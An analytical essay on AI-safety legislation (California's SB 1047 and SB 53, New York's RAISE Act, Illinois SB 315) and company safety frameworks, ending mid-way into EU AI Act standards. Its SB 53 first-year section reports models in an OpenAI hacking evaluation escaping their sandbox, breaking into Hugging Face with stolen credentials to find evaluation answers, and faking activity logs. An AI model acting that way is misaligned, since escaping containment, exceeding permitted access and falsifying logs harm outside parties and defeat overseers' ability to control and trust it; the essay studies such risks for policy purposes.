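Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and some of the same groups campaigned for each, so comparing them gives better evidence than usual about what changed the outcome.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have made the developers of very large models responsible for preventing severe harm. According to staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or help to cause critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked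 compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the definition of covered models, putting a public body in charge of part of the standards-setting.

The bill would have let a developer be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train its model if the model killed or injured people, damaged property or created an imminent risk to public safety, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $100 million, the smallest the bill covered, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

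In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs the bill and helps to draft and promote it, so sponsors do both policy work and advocacy. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (a youth-led group now called Encode) and Economic Security California Action. The bill included a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster for researchers.

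OpenAI and other large technology companies fought SB 1047, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Eight Californian members of Congress also took the unusual step of writing to Newsom about a state bill, and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". In 2026, two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thought federal law was the better way to regulate AI.

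The Legislature passed the bill anyway. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model and would apply strict rules to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone. But he wanted a law based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

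### The governor's working group

Newsom then commissioned that evidence from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Most governance researchers have to look for someone in power to read their work, but this group had the governor from the start. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and on 17 June released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which endorsed no particular bill.

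The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. AI companies know far more about their models than any government does, so the state should let them design their own safety practices, make them disclose what they do, and give outsiders ways to check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie guide to carrying out the resulting law, explains this approach as a response to the dilemma that acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. A disclosure law at least gives officials evidence for their next decision.

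On transparency, the report recommended that developers disclose the risks they find, what they do about them and how the two are connected. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes cancer and hid it.

The report said transparency was not enough without outside assessment, because developers can only disclose what they know. It noted that the developers of some prominent models had evaluated the risks themselves or hired contractors to do so. Independent outsiders, it said, would be more numerous and more varied, and would have no commercial ties to the company. Commenters on the draft replied that there were too few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards for them to apply.

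The report proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also found a gap in whistleblower law. Existing protections mostly cover people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The report suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of good-faith warnings.

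Its advice on scope was less convenient for Wiener. It advised legislators to use training compute, if at all, as a first filter, and to be cautious about thresholds based on company size. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential model, while a revenue test might catch a huge firm in another industry that was only trying AI out. It also recommended making any threshold easy to change.

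Forecasting played a smaller part. Newsom had asked for a "trajectory analysis", and the report quoted the companies' warnings about their own next models. OpenAI, for example, expected its models to soon cross its threshold for helping novices create known biological threats. The Assembly committee's staff used published projections of training compute and cited *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, on when AI might match people at most cognitive tasks. These forecasts supported the case for acting soon, but no clause of SB 53 depends on their dates.

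### From the report to a bill

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a smaller bill about CalCompute and whistleblowers. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in that form, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the later amendments. Senator Scott Wiener announced those amendments on 9 July, three weeks after the working group reported. They would turn the bill into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office, describes them as drawing on the working group's report.

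The sponsors were now Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Encode AI (2025) described the bill as putting into law the report's recommendations and voluntary promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. In a letter to the Assembly, the Secure AI Project and its allies matched passages of the report to parts of the bill. They traced one clause, which required developers to explain their reasons for releasing a model, to the report's sentence about the reasoning companies use to justify safety decisions. The letter was written to persuade, so its writers chose passages that matched, but the wording is close enough to show that the bill's drafters worked from the report.

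In July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, found that the bill omitted outside assessment, one of the report's main points. Wiener agreed to add annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. He also agreed that developers should publish the capability thresholds they used to judge danger and tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one.

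The same amendments limited the bill to developers with revenue above $100 million. The committee's staff noted that Anthropic had recently used this figure in its own proposal for a transparency law. The bill therefore included Anthropic's figure two months before the company endorsed it.

Opponents also quoted the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed to the doubts it raised about compute and company size, and to its warning against publishing details of specific vulnerabilities. They also wanted the law to address only the risk that AI adds beyond older tools such as search engines, as the report had advised. The final text partly does this by excluding risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

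### What bargaining removed

On 5 September, with the session nearly over, Wiener amended the bill again. The committee listed thirteen changes in its September analysis and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 after the July 2025 committee amendments | SB 53 as signed |
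|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, besides the compute test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| Safety plan | Write one and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Explain the decision to release | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
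| Full shutdown | Must be possible | Disclose whether it is possible | No specific duty |
| Independent audit | Annual | Annual from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Attorney General within 15 days | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Power to update the scope | New state board | Attorney General | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
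| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million |

Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. The table supports that description. SB 1047 set the level of safety companies had to achieve. Under SB 53, a company chooses its own safeguards and can be fined for not following them. The company must describe how it takes account of national and international standards and industry practice, but the law sets no standard of its own.

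The final law includes weaker versions of the transparency recommendations. Large developers must publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The July text would have made public the assessments of models used only inside the company, but developers now send the state confidential summaries instead.

The final text also narrows the incidents that companies must report. Under the July version, they had to report any theft of a model's weights, a loss of control that damaged property, and a model's first crossing of a danger threshold. The signed law covers theft of weights or loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers certain kinds of deception by a model and harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,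 or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The law is stronger on what whistleblowers can report than on who is protected. It makes a company's published framework binding, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is now reporting a breach of the law. This closes part of the gap that the working group had found. But the September amendments removed protection for contractors, including outside testers, and the final text covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) criticised the late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

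The final text departs from the report on outside assessment and scope. Developers must say how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. The revenue threshold rose fivefold, although the report had warned against such thresholds and the trade groups had quoted the warning. The Attorney General also lost the power to update the definitions by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The definitions can now fall behind the technology unless the Legislature passes another law.

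The final law cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but it also removed the July text's leniency for minor breaches. In the July text, the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly endangered people more than once. A minor, unintentional breach carried a fine of at most $10,000, which a first offender could avoid by fixing the breach within 30 days. The final law has one ceiling of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and no such grace period. A company that files a document late could therefore face a larger fine than under the July text, which the trade groups complained about. Even so, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

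### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Both bills passed the Legislature, so what needs explaining is why one governor changed his answer.

A broad coalition supported the bill. More than 50 organisations registered in favour, including the state's labour federation, the University of California, children's groups, AI safety researchers and Anthropic, though the list counts Encode under three names. Nine registered against the bill or opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee warned that some groups had not had time to update their positions after the September changes. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called the signing the end of a "multi-year campaign", which is fair because the campaign for SB 1047 had already brought the issue to the governor. But a majority of legislators had voted for SB 1047, the stronger bill, in 2024.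 A coalition can help keep a bill under consideration and make a second veto more embarrassing, though both effects are hard to measure.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments, and praised it for relying on disclosure where SB 1047 had relied on "prescriptive technical mandates". It said the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety disclosures to keep up with rivals. The endorsement helped to counter the claim that no leading developer could accept the law. It came too late to have shaped the bill's text, although the company may have had influence in private and its revenue figure had appeared in July. Anthropic's approval also does not guarantee a signature, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after the company told him in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably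 outweighed its costs.

Other companies supported SB 53 later or not at all. The Next Web reports that OpenAI supported it only after Newsom signed it. The United States Studies Centre says OpenAI and Meta both gave soft support while warning against a patchwork of state laws. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill to the end, so narrowing it did not win over the whole industry.

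There is a stronger case that the working group's report shaped SB 53. Newsom had said he wanted a law based on evidence, and his own experts gave him principles for one, so he could sign SB 53 without admitting that his veto of SB 1047 had been a mistake. The report also gave the drafters several provisions and a phrase, "trust but verify", that both Anthropic and the sponsors used. But most of the law's content predates the report. SB 1047 already had safety protocols, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and the leading companies had already promised to publish safety policies. The report recommended outside assessment, but the bill lost its audits after industry resisted.

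The best-supported explanation is that Newsom signed because the bill required much less of companies. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener said he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". As the bill's author, Wiener had little reason to exaggerate how far he had to compromise. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules.

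The stated reasons for the veto only partly fit this explanation. SB 53 also applies to the largest models regardless of where people use them, and its revenue test makes it narrower than SB 1047. If Newsom's objection to scope had been decisive, he would presumably have vetoed SB 53 too. He may have cared less about scope when the duties were lighter, which would be reasonable, because requiring disclosure for the wrong model does less damage than banning its release. The report probably made signing easier, but a lighter bill without the report seems more likely to have become law than SB 1047 with it.

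### New York, Illinois and the audit requirement

New York's bill also influenced California's. Assemblymember Alex Bores's RAISE Act had already passed both houses when Bauer-Kahan's committee considered SB 53 in July 2025, and the committee's staff used it as a model. They cited RAISE's 72-hour reporting deadline when they asked whether California's 15 days were too slow. Their question led to a rule that companies must report an imminent danger to life to the authorities within 24 hours. The staff also cited an audit requirement in a version of RAISE when they proposed one for SB 53.

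SB 53 in turn appears to have influenced New York's RAISE Act. New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill that has already passed, and in October 2025 MultiState predicted that Kathy Hochul might use this power to bring RAISE closer to SB 53. It argued that more uniform state laws would also help to answer complaints about a patchwork. The bill Hochul received had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law that takes effect in January 2027 caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both figures match California's. The law keeps the 72-hour deadline. Bores wrote the bill, but Hochul had the power to adopt California's figures, and the match after MultiState's prediction is good evidence that she did.

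Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired both the New York and Illinois laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three share transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their main elements. OpenAI backed the New York and Illinois laws, although both are stricter than SB 53, which the company had declined to support before it was signed. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the basis of a national standard. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that this seemed to him similar to normal federalism.

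Illinois also adopted the audits that California had dropped. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That is two years earlier than the start date Wiener had accepted before giving up the audits. An audit requirement had been in SB 1047 in 2024, before the working group existed, and returned in a version of RAISE and in the July text of SB 53. Researchers improved the arguments for audits, but they didn't introduce the idea to this line of bills.

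The audits in these bills also differ from what the working group had recommended. The group mainly wanted independent testers to look for dangers in models that the developer had missed. The auditor in the July text of SB 53 would have checked whether a company had followed its own safety plan, and whether the plan was clear enough to check. A company with a weak plan could pass such an audit every year, and an outside tester might still find a serious danger in a model whose developer had followed its plan.

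### SB 53 in its first year

Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in November 2025 that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to check compliance. The Midas Project, an outside watchdog that had registered in support of SB 53, made the first public accusation within six weeks of the law taking effect on 1 January 2026. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. The July text of the bill would have required an auditor to report ambiguity of this kind, but the final law did not require an audit.

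A much larger test came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block this. The models found an unknown flaw in the evaluation environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials among other methods, apparently looking for the answers to the evaluation. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some faked parts of their activity logs.

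SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been physically injured. The clause on deceptive models covers deception only outside tests designed to provoke it, and only where there is a material increase in catastrophic risk. The September 2025 bargain probably made a difference, because the July text covered loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property, and a break-in at another company could well have qualified. Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the incident too, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

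The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let outside investigators in, but on its own terms. The investigators covered 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to cover conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. Calvin welcomed the request but found the company's account of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny". California's legislative session had only days left. OpenAI's position had changed a great deal since 2024, and the hack seems to have been the immediate cause, since no earlier campaign had moved the company that far.

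The state has also used other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office also monitors the wider industry's compliance with state law. In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, as Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed before the signing (*What They Are Saying*). To win a penalty under SB 53, Bonta would have to prove something narrower, such as a misleading statement or a breach of OpenAI's own framework.

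By January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to change the law's definitions, and the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must start publishing annual, anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. Some of the people who shaped the policy now work for the bodies it affects. Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie guide, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

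In December 2026, before the summaries came out, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which builds on SB 53, with the Assembly's speaker as co-author. In *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that legislators are again considering independent auditors, this time stationed inside the AI companies.

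## Company safety frameworks: from voluntary policy to legal duty

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write their own safety framework, publish it and follow it. Several had been doing so voluntarily since 2023. A small research group, not a standards body, proposed the format. Three leading companies adopted it, and many of their competitors followed before any legislature acted.

### The proposal for responsible scaling

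ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a developer's statement of which abilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop releasing or building more capable models until those protections improve. METR asked for five components: limits (the findings that would make it unsafe to continue), protections, a testing procedure, a planned response that includes pausing, and ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its word.

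Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. A developer that couldn't reliably stop users from getting this help would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it couldn't protect the model's weights from theft, it would also have to stop developing such models until its security improved.

People who disagreed about the danger could still agree on RSPs, because development would halt if tests found dangerous abilities and continue if they didn't. METR also saw RSPs as practice for regulation, because companies could try out procedures quickly and regulators could later adopt what worked. It expected voluntary promises to be insufficient, and in October 2023, after some readers objected, it clarified that it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation.

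In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea with METR recalls that a more immediate aim was to get companies to build safeguards quickly. A company that has declared a model unsafe without certain safeguards has a strong reason to do so.

Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging the other two. The order of publication is consistent with that claim, but METR was consulting several parties at the time, so the companies may instead have drawn on a common source.

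### How a threshold works

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons is the best example because the company has applied it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the capability level as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

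Anthropic's staff test whether a model has reached this level and write up the evidence. The first version of the policy specified tests in advance. From October 2024, staff instead had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough below the threshold.

If they can't make that argument, the model needs the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards. These include classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also restricts access to the model's weights and pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

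Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, although the evidence did not settle whether its models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. The threshold led to action only because the company chose to apply the safeguards despite this uncertainty.

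OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

### From Seoul to the statutes

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve that had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised but not published. Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. The summit spread the practice well beyond the three companies that started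 it, but couldn't compel any company to take part.

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, described what the frameworks have in common. The frameworks typically cover how a company identifies risks, what thresholds it sets, which safeguards it uses, when it would pause and who decides. Companies now also use the Forum to share information they don't want to publish. Amazon, for instance, promises to share attack patterns through it, and Anthropic promised in 2025 to pass on findings about dangerous weapons-related abilities.

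California, New York and Illinois then made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send theirs to the European Commission's AI Office. Encode, a campaign group that sponsored California's law, traced the bill partly to the companies' own promises. This is good evidence that the law grew out of the voluntary practice, because a campaign group has little reason to give companies credit for its bill.

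### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score could range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

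Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest total score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best provision on each point would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what their competitors already do. The gap between the median and the combined score was widest in governance, where they were 20% and 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit, although banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors.

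The companies did best on describing how they decide whether to proceed with a model, with ten scoring at least 50%. They did much worse on the criteria that should guide this decision, and all scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. The median score on safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

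These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with good private practices but a short document would score badly, and one that ignores its full document would score well. A threshold also earns marks even if the company has set it too high to catch anything. The ranking depends on the method too. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The findings about what the documents leave out are more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check them.

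### Whether companies comply

There is much less evidence on compliance. Stelling and colleagues describe one clear failure. In 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, although the company had committed to sharing them. xAI's draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework, published a month after the model's release, left the thresholds out.

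In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy that specified it, left out some standard techniques for getting a model's best performance, and failed to design its tests in one area to show a required safety margin. The company judged the risk minimal in every case. It addressed three of the four partly by rewriting the policy; for example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may have been sensible, since staff said the short one had led to rushed tests, but the change also shows how easily a company can move a deadline that it set itself and missed.

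Outside reviewers could supply better evidence, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that compliance with a vague commitment is a matter of interpretation. It suggests, among other remedies, translating each promise into specific controls that a reviewer can check, as auditors already do in finance. Anthropic now commissions a review roughly once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

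### The rewrites of 2025 and 2026

Several companies have since made their promises less specific.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | AI research speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI research speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
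| Google DeepMind | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| OpenAI | A team looks for new kinds of risk | No such commitment |
| Anthropic | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Plans for the company, and separate recommendations for the whole industry |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also began to allow arguments based on how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Under that kind of rule, if one company lowers its standards, the next can follow. The Frontier Model Forum has argued, however, that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors continue to use weaker safeguards.

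Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still included that public commitment. The company gave three reasons: its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. For the third, it cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

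METR's original proposal had allowed for this problem. A developer could continue if it found the risk from its competitors unacceptable and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, but had to say openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic has kept part of that idea. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, and its board and the Trust must both approve any decision that relies on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous. It still commits to delaying a very capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. Under METR's proposal, continuing was an exception to a general duty to pause, whereas Anthropic now promises to pause only in particular circumstances.

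Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report. The company also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the added transparency but noted that most of it relies on self-reporting. It argued that honesty about constraints was better than promises the company would not keep, but warned that competitors might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

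Even the revised policy leaves a lot to interpretation, including its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of three in a normal year, progress is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, making progress 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company said in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the definition covers expected as well as observed progress. But the strictest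 requirement for outside review applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a company employee, makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy.

### OpenAI's move to safety cases

OpenAI began to rewrite its framework under more pressure. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, it announced preliminary evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in and this evidence as reasons for new safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety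 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that new monitoring added about 20% to the company's computing costs.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rewrite had therefore not kept Astra from being rated Critical, and OpenAI accepted that it needed stronger safeguards. It is hard to say how much of this the framework caused, because the break-in alone would have been reason enough to tighten security.

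OpenAI then turned to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Other safety-critical industries already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases to the company's own process, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release.

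Stelling and colleagues describe three possible arguments in an AI safety case: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks dangerous hacking ability, so it has to rely on the other two arguments, which are harder to test.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and now prefers to ask what a developer should be able to argue. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but deciding whether an argument is good enough takes more judgment than checking whether a control is in place. At both companies, management still makes that decision, overseen by the board. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. OpenAI has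 taken a step towards outside scrutiny. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR proposed the format for these safety frameworks in 2023 and is now helping to check how one company applies it.

### Promises a company can revise

A fair criticism of this system is that firms write their own rules. A company chooses which dangers to test for, sets the thresholds, interprets the results and decides what to do. A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, xAI has written that it "may" notify law enforcement, so it would hardly be breaking a promise if it didn't. But fear of penalties can't explain every loosening, since xAI made its changes in August 2025, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

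Supporters of the law reply that it made existing promises enforceable. Before 2026, xAI risked only criticism when it released Grok 4 without the results it had promised. A large developer that did the same today would break California law whatever its framework said, because SB 53 separately requires a summary of the risk assessment at release. A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

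The reply is weaker when a company can change the promise. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The new version need not be as strict as the old one. A company presumably remains liable for breaking the version in force at the time, but a revision can make the same conduct lawful from then on. The law therefore requires developers to follow their current framework and give public notice of material changes. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent it from doing so.

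That promise may not have been legally binding, because both companies now keep separate documents for compliance. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and says its RSP is a voluntary policy that doesn't try to cover every legal obligation. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the Californian and European rules, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* will change as the company's processes and the regulations do. A company can keep ambitious promises in one document and enforceable ones in another. This removes some of the incentive to weaken the ambitious document, but anyone who wants to enforce a promise must first check which document contains it. An employee who reports a breach and hopes for protection under SB 53's whistleblower rules probably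 has to check this too.

Legislators could close the gap by setting minimum contents that every revision must keep. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by specifying criteria that a framework must meet. In the United States, OpenAI now asks Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Meanwhile, it says it will work on shared standards with other leading developers, with or without government support. A shared standard would make it harder for one company to loosen its framework alone, but the companies could still agree to loosen the standard.

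## European standards for the AI Act

Most of the EU's AI Act deals with systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, runs critical infrastructure or helps the police. This software is more ordinary than the few very capable models that company safety frameworks cover. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make the systems accurate and secure. The legislators left most of the technical detail to two private standards bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology).

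Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by having legislators set broad "essential requirements" and standards bodies work out what a manufacturer has to do to meet them. The AI Act follows this approach, but its requirements also protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. Standards committees have much less practice writing specifications for these rights than for electrical safety.

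### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

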